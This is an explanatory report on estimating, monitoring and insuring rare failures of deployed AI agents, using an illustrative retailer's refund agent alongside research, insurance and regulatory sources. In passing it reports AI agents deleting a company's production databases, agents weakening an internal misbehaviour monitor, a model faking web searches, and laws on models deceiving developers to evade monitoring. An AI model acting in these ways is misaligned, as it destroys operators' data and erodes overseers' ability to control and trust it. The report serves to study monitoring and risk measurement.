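Some insurers are selling cover for AI failures, while others are removing it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 expressly cover some AI losses. Munich Re, for example, has insured companies against worsening model performance since 2018, and the specialist firm Armilla offers cover for made-up answers and other AI liability. The study relied on public material, including marketing, so its results show what insurers claim to cover, not what they have paid.

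Until recently, many businesses could rely on older policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. If the refund agent disclosed a customer's address and a violent former partner used it to find and injure the customer, the retailer might have no cover for the claim.

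Some exclusions go further, such as one from the insurer Berkley that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Such broad wording may be hard to enforce, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer. An insurer may also file an exclusion without using it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no plans to implement the exclusions.

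By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), said most companies have not bought AI-specific insurance instead. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if the coverage gap looks large.

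Cyber insurers are more willing to cover AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece, says that leading cyber insurers now expressly cover it, though often with a low limit. A policy that pays up to $5 million for other losses might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also usually assume that an intruder caused the damage. In April 2026, a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Such a policy might not pay for that loss, because there was no intruder. It might not cover the refund agent's disclosures either, since the retailer gave the agent permission to open the files.

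Wrong refunds are a poor fit for insurance for a different reason. They cost about $24,000 every month, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to make a profit, so the retailer would save money by paying for them itself.

Losses from shared failures are the hardest to insure. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from one AI developer's mistake. Some cyber insurers already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. If the bad update came from the retailer's developer, such a policy might pay nothing towards the $6 million. If the update were the retailer's own and the $500,000 limit applied, the retailer would still have to pay the remaining $5.5 million.

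## When failures are too rare to measure

Whether the retailer or an insurer ends up paying for disclosures, somebody needs to know how often they happen. The figure used so far, one per 500,000 requests, is an assumption. Suppose the agent has now run for six months without a disclosure. That sounds reassuring, but at the assumed rate it would happen 30% of the time. (The retailer's figures are still illustrative.)

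### The rule of three

Suppose each request has the same small chance p of leading to a disclosure, independently of the others. The chance of no disclosures in n requests is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, we look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

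p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after n independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support a rate of at most one disclosure in 500,000 requests, the retailer needs 1.5 million requests without a disclosure, which takes 15 months. Restricting the agent's access to customer files costs more than it saves if the rate is below one in 960,000. To show that the rate is that low, the retailer needs 2.88 million requests without a disclosure, which takes about 29 months.

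A good agent can easily fail this test. To have even a 50% chance of going 29 months without a disclosure, it would have to disclose files only once per 4.2 million requests, less than a quarter of the break-even rate. If one disclosure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the retailer needs about 46 months instead of 29.

Estimating the rate takes far longer than setting an upper bound on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, requires about 10 million random cases. By the same formula, the retailer would need 50 million requests to measure its disclosure rate, which would take about 42 years.

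All of this assumes the retailer notices every disclosure. If it notices only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n and the 29 months become 58.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues gave language models many versions of the same school math problems with different names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. If the refund agent discloses files only when the order database is overloaded in the week before Christmas, most of the 2.88 million requests are irrelevant, because 29 months include only two or three such weeks.

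### Why an update may void the record

A record with no failures covers only the versions of the model and prompt that produced it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four successive OpenAI models gave prohibited replies to real ChatGPT users.

| Prohibited replies per 100,000 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
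|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

GPT-5's rate of self-harm replies would have been a good guide to GPT-5.1's, but its rate of extremist replies would have been too low by a factor of about 18. Some of that change may be chance, because the counts are so small. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and nobody could have known which 11 from GPT-5.2's record alone.

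The retailer updates its agent every month. If requests handled before an update no longer count as evidence, the retailer never has more than 100,000 relevant requests, and the lowest upper bound it can establish is one disclosure per 33,000 requests. At that rate, disclosures would cost $600,000 a month.

Discarding the whole record is too strict if an update only rewords the agent's greeting. The retailer could keep the record after small changes and start a new one when the model, the tools or the permissions change. But it would be relying on its own judgement about which changes are small.

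An update could also match customers to the wrong files, and the retailer has even less evidence about that risk. Each update counts as only one case, regardless of how many requests it handled. After 29 clean updates, up to 10% of updates could still be bad. Supporting the guess of one in 200 would take 600 clean updates, or 50 years.

Replaying old conversations on the new version before release is one way to rebuild a record quickly. Williams and colleagues did this, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in use. Their least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted, apparently because the replay didn't reproduce the real system closely enough.

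The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly one in 35,000, because they wanted to be nearly certain of seeing at least ten examples. The refund agent's disclosures are about 14 times rarer than that. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

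Cost would limit the retailer too. The agent costs 20 cents per request to run. If replaying a request costs the same, replaying 1.5 million after an update would cost $300,000, to check for a failure with an expected loss of $40,000 a month.

### Starting from a prior estimate

A Bayesian estimate combines the record with what the operator believed beforehand. The operator expresses that belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates. For rare failures, a gamma distribution is convenient. It has a shape, a, and a second number, b, which here is measured in requests, and its mean is a/b. After k disclosures in n requests, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is another gamma distribution, and its mean is:

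posterior mean = (a + k) / (b + n)

Suppose the retailer starts with a prior that has a shape of 1 and a mean of one disclosure in 500,000, so b is 500,000. After six clean months, k is 0 and n is 600,000. The posterior mean is one in 1.1 million, which is below the break-even rate of one in 960,000. With this shape and no disclosures, the 95% upper bound is 3/(b + n), or about one in 367,000, which is well above break-even.

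The decision therefore depends on which estimate of the disclosure rate the retailer uses. Full autonomy would cost about $2,300 a month less than restricted access at the posterior mean, but about $30,500 a month more at the upper bound. Expected cost rises in proportion to the disclosure rate, so a retailer that only wants the lowest average cost should use the mean. A retailer that could not survive a run of disclosures, or that has promised its customers a maximum rate, should use the upper bound.

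The prior has the same effect on the upper bound as 500,000 extra clean requests, or five months of traffic. Setting b to zero removes that effect and gives the rule of three again. With the prior, the retailer reaches an upper bound below break-even in about 24 months instead of 29, but only because of what the prior assumes.

It also assumed a level of confidence in the prior's mean. These three priors all have a mean of one in 500,000, but a larger shape parameter means more confidence in that value.

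| Shape of the prior | Mean after six clean months | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | one in 1.7 million | one in 443,000 |
| 1 | one in 1.1 million | one in 367,000 |
| 2 | one in 800,000 | one in 337,000 |

With a shape of 2, even the posterior mean is above break-even, so the retailer would keep the restriction. Two managers could agree on the starting estimate and see the same six months of data, yet reach opposite decisions because they chose different shapes.

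A single disclosure can also reverse the decision. A disclosure in the seventh month would raise the posterior mean under the original prior to one in 600,000.

Some analysts prefer a prior that carries almost no information. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count and one case to the total. For six months without a failure, this gives an estimated failure rate of one in 1.2 million, again below break-even. The adjustment is a reasonable way to avoid estimating a rate of zero, but the figure comes almost entirely from the added half failure.

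The Bayesian method is still useful because it requires the retailer to write down its assumptions. A retailer with good evidence from elsewhere, such as a borrowed loss distribution that fits its agent well, can put that evidence into the prior and act without waiting two years.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

The methods so far treat each query as either a failure or a success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. Because a model's answers vary between runs, a query that produced a safe answer may still have had, say, a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

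Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse queries than a small test does. Jones and colleagues found that these extremes grow in a regular way. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the ten highest scores from the test against the logarithm of how rare each score is, fit a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions.

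Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for queries that are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent falls to 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, far more often than any query in the test.

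To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results from much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

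Coming within a factor of ten is impressive for an extrapolation this long, but that is still a large error for a budget. An error of that size could turn the retailer's $40,000 a month into $4,000 or $400,000. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been very far off.

Counting harmful answers would have required many samples per query, so in most tests Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. That probability leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the forecasts were still right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more often than not.

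The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model, but they tested neither. For the refund agent, the method would not account for a phrase that fraudsters invent next month.

Even with a steady stream of customers, the method works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary requests to the worst. Suppose one request in 50,000 has a 10% chance of causing a disclosure and every other request has no chance. This gives the assumed rate of one in 500,000. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly contain none of the dangerous ones, and the results from the other requests would not show that dangerous ones exist.

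### Later work on rare model behaviour

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate harm directly instead of using the shortcut. They alter the model's internal calculations to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

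They also found that small changes in wording greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. One model had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the question was reworded. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from other wordings.

Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risk among 70% of their queries using estimates from the other 30%. The test was fairly easy because the 7,725 queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every query in the 70% had rewordings of the same original in the 30%. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which a retailer that rents its model doesn't have.

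Kim and colleagues use the fact that failures cluster. Their method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and corrects for the uneven sampling. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing. But it learns from failures it has already found, so a round of testing that finds none doesn't improve it. At one failure in 500,000, the retailer's first several rounds would probably find none.

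Another approach is to reach a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, makes small changes to them, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of five stages, the final event has a probability of one in 100,000. The method needs only a model's answers, in some cases as few as 200. However, the researchers applied it to very long and repetitive answers, and generated the prompts by a random process that doesn't imitate real users. They warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often something happens in deployment.

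Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several estimators on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models, for which they knew the true probabilities. Some estimators never found an input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of zero. Among the others, one that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, and a less biased one often did best when both kinds of error counted equally. An operator worried about disclosures should probably prefer the one that tends to overestimate.

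These methods let evaluators measure a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs with less effort, but evaluators still need to know what inputs the system will receive.

### The miles needed to prove a car safe

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem measuring death rates. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

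Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could pass the equivalent test for injuries in about two months. Evidence about self-driving cars has also come from injuries before deaths. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the self-driving company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers, using 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with no one at the wheel. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. At the average rate for human drivers, only about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence that the cars were safer. Waymo's cars have driven much farther since, but even over 200 million miles the expected number is only about two.

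The injury results are strong evidence that the cars are safer in the cities where they drive. We can infer that the cars prevent deaths to the same degree only if deaths and serious injuries have similar causes. That is plausible, because a slightly faster collision can turn a serious injury into a death. Wrong refunds and disclosures are much less likely to have similar causes, so the retailer can't use its many records of wrong refunds to judge the risk of disclosures.

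Cars also have a well-measured benchmark, since governments count road deaths and estimate the miles people drive. But the retailer probably doesn't know how often its clerks used to send files to the wrong people.

### Why regulators withdrew banks' own models

Banks have long kept records of operational losses from events such as fraud, failed computer systems and lawsuits. From 2004, the Basel Committee's rules let banks calculate the capital they needed for these losses with their own models, if their regulators approved. The model had to estimate the 99.9% value at risk over one year, a loss that a bank would exceed about once in a thousand years. Banks generally needed only five years of their own records, so they also used scenarios, judgement and data on other banks' losses.

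In 2016 the Committee proposed withdrawing these models, and in 2017 it replaced them with a standard formula based on a bank's income and its average losses over ten years. Its main reasons were that the models were too complex and that banks' modelling practices differed too much for their results to be comparable. Both problems had made capital requirements vary more and reduced confidence in them.

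These are reasons against using such models to set a legal minimum, where a bank gains by choosing assumptions that lower its result. Banks still have reason to model their own losses, and they do. The retailer can likewise use a scenario model to decide which safeguard to add. But if two retailers report expected shortfalls of $300,000 and $900,000, a regulator or an insurer should not conclude that one agent is safer, because the difference may come from the retailers' guesses about bad updates.

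The standard formula also has a weakness, because it relies on ten years of past losses, which contain little information about a disaster that hasn't happened. Its results are easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Why incident databases can't supply a rate

If one retailer has too few failures to count, it might look for other companies' failures in public databases, such as the AI Incident Database or the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The number of incidents in such a database is the product of four things:

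listed incidents = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share listed

Only the number of listed incidents is known, not the number of requests or the share of incidents that were noticed and listed. Suppose a database lists 20 disclosures by customer service agents in a year. If companies handled 1 billion requests and 1% of disclosures were noticed and listed, the rate was one in 500,000. If they handled 10 billion requests and 10% were noticed and listed, it was one in 50 million.

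The share of incidents listed isn't constant either. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, according to Rao and colleagues. A chatbot that insults a famous customer will make the news, while one that sends an unknown customer's address to a stranger probably won't. If journalists lose interest in a kind of failure, the database will show fewer cases even if it is becoming more common. Rao and colleagues also cite research finding that each database uses its own criteria and that "AI incident" has no clear definition. Combining the databases would therefore count some events twice and mix different kinds of failure.

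Legal duties to report incidents could raise the share listed, but they wouldn't reveal the number of uses.

The databases are still useful for learning what can go wrong. A retailer that reads about an agent attaching the wrong customer's file can test its own agent for that failure. The reported losses may also help with a scenario model, though they will tend to be too high if small incidents go unreported.

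### Near misses and pooled records

A near miss is a failure that began but caused no loss. For example, the refund agent may open the wrong customer's file but send nothing from it. Suppose the agent opens a wrong file once per 10,000 requests and discloses it in 2% of those cases. That gives one disclosure per 500,000 requests, but about ten near misses a month.

Near misses give an early warning. If an update doubled them to 20 in a month, the retailer could be fairly sure that something had changed, because 20 or more would otherwise occur in only about one month in 290. Detecting a doubling in actual disclosures would take years.

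Near misses don't automatically give a better estimate of the disclosure rate. In six months, the agent would open about 60 wrong files. If it disclosed none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the chance that a wrong file leads to a disclosure. Multiplying 5% by the one-in-10,000 chance of opening a wrong file gives one in 200,000. The retailer would have got the same bound from 600,000 requests with no disclosures, without recording any near misses.

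To learn more, the retailer has to measure the second step separately. It could deliberately give the agent the wrong file in 1,000 test conversations with invented customers. If the agent disclosed information from the file in 20 of those conversations, the estimate would be one disclosure per 500,000 requests, with a range of roughly one in 300,000 to one in 830,000. The whole range is above break-even, so the retailer could justify the restriction after six months instead of waiting for years. The test's main weakness is that the agent may behave differently with a planted file.

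Pooling data is faster still. If 29 retailers used the same agent in the same way, they could together collect 2.9 million requests in a month, which would take one of them about 29 months. They would need to share only the number of requests and disclosures for each version, not the conversations.

But the retailers may not be alike. Suppose 28 of the agents never disclose a file, while the last one, connected to a badly organised customer database, discloses three a month. The pooled rate is about one in 967,000, just better than break-even, but the retailer using that last agent is losing $600,000 a month and would notice only if it also kept its own count.

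## When the operator cannot see what it needs

Keeping its own count would help the retailer with the badly organised database only if it noticed its disclosures. Suppose its agent sends three files a month to strangers, and none of the strangers reports it. The retailer then has a clean record after one year and a clean record after ten. When failures are rare, waiting produces evidence, because sooner or later one happens. When failures happen out of sight, waiting only makes the clean record longer and more convincing. (The retailer's figures are still illustrative.)

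### One refund request, four companies

So far the retailer has been able to fill in every field of its record, from the model version to the final outcome, but a retailer that rents its agent often can't. Suppose it rents the agent from a software supplier, the supplier pays a developer for the use of a model, and the model runs on a cloud host's computers.

| Company | What it usually sees | What it usually doesn't see |
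|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The customer's message, the reply, the payment, any later dispute | The supplier's instructions to the model, the exact model version |
| Software supplier | Instructions, tool calls, the text going into and out of the model | Whether the refund was right |
| Model developer | The exact model version, and the text for as long as it keeps it | The retailer's orders and accounts, the outcome |
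| Cloud host | Load, errors and timing | What the messages contain |

A customer asks about a cracked kettle, and the agent replies with another customer's file attached. The retailer finds out only when the customer writes back, and its records contain the reply but no explanation. The supplier's log shows that the customer typed order 70481 and the agent looked up order 70418. The supplier can also tell that the model, not its own software, swapped the digits. Only the developer knows whether it changed the model two days earlier, or whether other companies' agents have started swapping digits too. The retailer's only contract is with the supplier, so it may have no right to ask the developer.

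It may also ask too late, after the developer has deleted its text.

Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and the companies that build on models each have only partial information. Developers, for example, don't know how people use their models unless their customers monitor this and tell them. Srikumar and Nguyen add that a bank willing to pay for complete logs of its agents couldn't assemble them, because the data is spread across companies that don't share it.

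### Other reasons the record is missing

Sometimes a company wants to share its records but isn't allowed to. Activity logs can contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite. These rules protect people like the customer with the cracked kettle, who never agreed to let a model developer's staff study a photograph of her kitchen.

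Some developers offer business customers a service that doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. A retailer handling home addresses might sensibly choose it to protect privacy. But the developer then can't review what its model wrote, so the retailer or its supplier has to keep the only copy.

Staff can also use AI outside the system. Participants in the NIST workshops said that employees with an approved AI tool may still use a personal account for some questions. If a clerk pastes a complaint into a personal chatbot to draft a reply, the retailer's log doesn't include the request or the customer data that left the company. The retailer can't estimate a failure rate for this use because it doesn't know how many requests there were.

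Other information the operator needs is hidden inside the model. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find an objective concealed in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but a retailer that rents its model has no more access than that team.

The model may also change without the retailer knowing. The Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a supplier can substitute a new model, give it access to more customer information or switch on new features after the buyer has approved the product. Existing contracts may not require the supplier to give proper notice of these changes. An investigation after an incident may also depend on whether the contract gives the buyer a right to the supplier's technical records.

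Bajaj gives an example from March 2023, when developers using GPT-4 noticed changes in how it followed instructions and wrote code, without any announced update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change after about a week, and no monitoring alert went off. The date is a little doubtful, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of that month. An unannounced change could also leave the retailer relying on a clean record that no longer applies.

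The retailer can get some warning by sending the same 200 test requests to the agent every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This would reveal a large change in behaviour but could easily miss one that affected only rare requests. A contract that requires notice of every change is better, if the supplier will sign it.

When a developer releases a model openly, it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone can download and run a copy. An operator running its own copy can record everything and even inspect the model's internal calculations. The developer can't see who is running the model, how they have altered it or what harm has followed, and it can't withdraw the copies. Workshop participants raised the worst case, in which someone retrains a model to produce sexual images of children, and said that many organisations don't monitor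 for this.

### When the monitor fails silently

In all these cases an operator can at least know that it is missing something. It is worse off when its monitor has stopped working but the dashboard still looks healthy. Suppose an update to the supplier's software causes the refund monitor to receive blank messages. A blank message contains no wrong refund, so the monitor passes every one. The dashboard shows that the service is online, replies are fast and the monitor has flagged nothing, which staff might take as good news.

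Bajaj uses the term evaluation blindness for cases where a system is failing, its measurements look the same as they would if it were working, and no other signal reveals the difference. Sometimes the operator could have detected the failure with a check it never installed, as with the blank messages. In other cases no available signal would have been enough, and the operator needs a new kind of evidence, such as people's judgements of the answers.

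Bajaj's cases include a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. On review, he couldn't tell them from real ones because they looked right. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and nothing checked its answer against the airline's policy. The British Post Office prosecuted more than 700 people who ran its branches because it trusted faulty accounts from a system called Horizon. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so this case is more about trusting records than about AI.

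In a study that Bajaj cites, an agent's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation, while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of what it had been. The system would have looked stable on a dashboard that showed only accuracy.

Bajaj also collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulators, company reports and the press, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to discovery was two hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours (a month) for failures of the evaluation itself.

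Bajaj's figures show that silent failures are common among incidents that become public, but an operator can't use the 53% to estimate what share of its own failures will be silent. Incidents reach court documents because they were serious, and working alarms may have kept others from becoming public. Bajaj also treats failures of evaluation as silent by definition, and all five of them count towards the 19. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or 45%. A second engineer independently sorted 20 incidents into the same categories as Bajaj, but this didn't test which ones were silent.

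Some basic checks would catch the blank messages. The retailer can compare the number of requests with the number of conversations the monitor has read, and check that those conversations contain text. It can also set an alarm for too few flags. The monitor normally flags about 44 requests a day, so a day with none almost certainly means something has broken.

A stronger check is to plant known failures. Each day, staff could add ten invented conversations with wrong refunds to the monitor's queue, without paying the refunds. A monitor that catches 80% of wrong refunds would flag about eight. If staff investigate whenever it flags four or fewer, they will have a false alarm about once in five months. If its sensitivity has fallen to 40%, they have a 63% chance of noticing each day. The anchors described earlier test only the monitor's scores, while planted failures can also test whether the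 alert reaches a clerk and whether the clerk acts on it. Staff need to exclude the planted failures from the failure count.

Planting failures matters most for disclosures. A working disclosure monitor reports nothing in 82% of months, so the retailer could wait a long time before it could tell one from a broken monitor, which never reports anything. If the retailer has the agent send an invented customer's file to a test address, a working monitor should alert it the same day. But planted failures test only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

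The monitored system can also limit what the operator sees. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. An operator should therefore keep its monitor's settings and alerts where the agent can't change them, and plant test failures without the agent's help.

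### How many companies monitor their AI

The most recent figures come from a report published on 20 October 2026 by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, which surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 38% said their organisation had not clearly defined who owned AI monitoring, and 42% said the main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it.

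In the same survey, 85% said it was important to see when an AI system makes things up, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor for this effectively. So at least 27% thought it was important but didn't say their organisation could do it effectively.

Splunk benefits if companies believe they need more monitoring, so the shortfall may look larger than it is. But it may also look smaller than it is, because the 58% is respondents' own opinion of their monitoring, and people whose monitor had failed silently would say it worked. A better survey would ask when the company last deliberately introduced a failure and whether anyone noticed.

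Independent evidence is less precise. The NIST workshops didn't count how many companies had each problem. Participants' reasons for weak monitoring included its cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the lack of any incentive to report incidents.

### Allowing for risk that nobody has seen

An operator that can't see everything could try to leave room for what it can't see. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose permitting an agent's action only under this condition:

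observed capacity ≥ bound on unobserved risk + safety margin

Observed capacity is an estimate of how well the action fits the agent's normal, acceptable behaviour. The bound on unobserved risk is the sum of three terms, which cover drift (a change in the agent's overall pattern of behaviour), bias (such as blocking one group of customers more often than the rest), and sequences of actions that look harmless individually.

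The rule is sensible, but how well it works depends on where the bound comes from. Marín and Chaudhary calculate all three terms from the operator's own logs. They measure drift by comparing recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with earlier ones, and bias by comparing block rates between groups. For sequences, they look for patterns described in advance. "Unobserved" therefore means visible in the log but not in any single action. None of the three terms changes if a clerk uses a personal chatbot, or if the agent sends the right file to the wrong address and the log records only which file it opened.

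In one of the paper's worked examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 that would require a second approval. The measure of drift reaches about 0.002, well below the alarm threshold of 0.085, and the system's overall health score barely moves. The system stops the fifth transfer because a fixed rule forbids three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together exceed it. The rule is a good one, but someone had to anticipate this kind of attack to write it.

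In another example, an agent that screens loan applications gradually rejects more people from a minority group. After 300 applications, the overall score predicts trouble after about 1,200 more, but the gap between groups would exceed its limit after about 180 more. The score misses this because it averages the gap with measures that are still healthy. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this problem, and their software responds to the gap directly.

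They present the three terms as a conjecture about which failures matter, and leave measured tests of the software for later work. Their settings contradict their stated preference for overestimating risk. When the software learns where to set its alarm for drift, it loses 2 points for a false alarm and only 1 for a missed problem, which pushes it towards missing more problems.

An operator can build a more defensible bound for one kind of failure at a time. A clerk costs $4 per request. The refund agent costs 20 cents to run and loses 24 cents in wrong refunds, so it saves $3.56 per request before counting disclosures. After six months without a disclosure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one disclosure per 200,000 requests. At $200,000 per disclosure, that bound amounts to $1 per request, well below the $3.56 saving.

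As before, missed disclosures raise the bound:

bound per request = $1 / share noticed

If staff notice fewer than 28% of disclosures, the bound exceeds $3.56 and the retailer should stop using the agent in this form. The agent's logs can't show what share staff notice, but the retailer can estimate it by planting disclosures. If it plants 20 and staff notice all of them, it can be 95% confident that staff would notice at least 86% of similar ones, which raises the bound to only $1.16. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so their combined confidence is at least 90%. The estimate from planting may not hold for other kinds of disclosure, because staff can plant only the kinds they can imagine.

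### What the law requires companies to record and report

The EU AI Act places its main duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market. Here that would be the software supplier. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident (Jones Walker, 2025). Operators of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents.

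In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new dates apply to the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so the duties will probably have little practical effect until the new dates.

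Two other sets of rules apply to the developers of advanced models. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their most capable models after release. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

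| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor performance after sale | In practice, probably from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Operators of high-risk systems | Keep logs for six months, report serious incidents to the provider | December 2027 or August 2028 |
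| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Monitor the most capable models, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Since January 2026 |

These rules would reveal little about the refund agent. Handling refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, although deciding which customers may buy on credit probably is. California's law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. European data protection law would cover a disclosed customer file, and the retailer would usually have 72 hours to notify the regulator, but the 72 hours begin when the retailer becomes aware of the disclosure.

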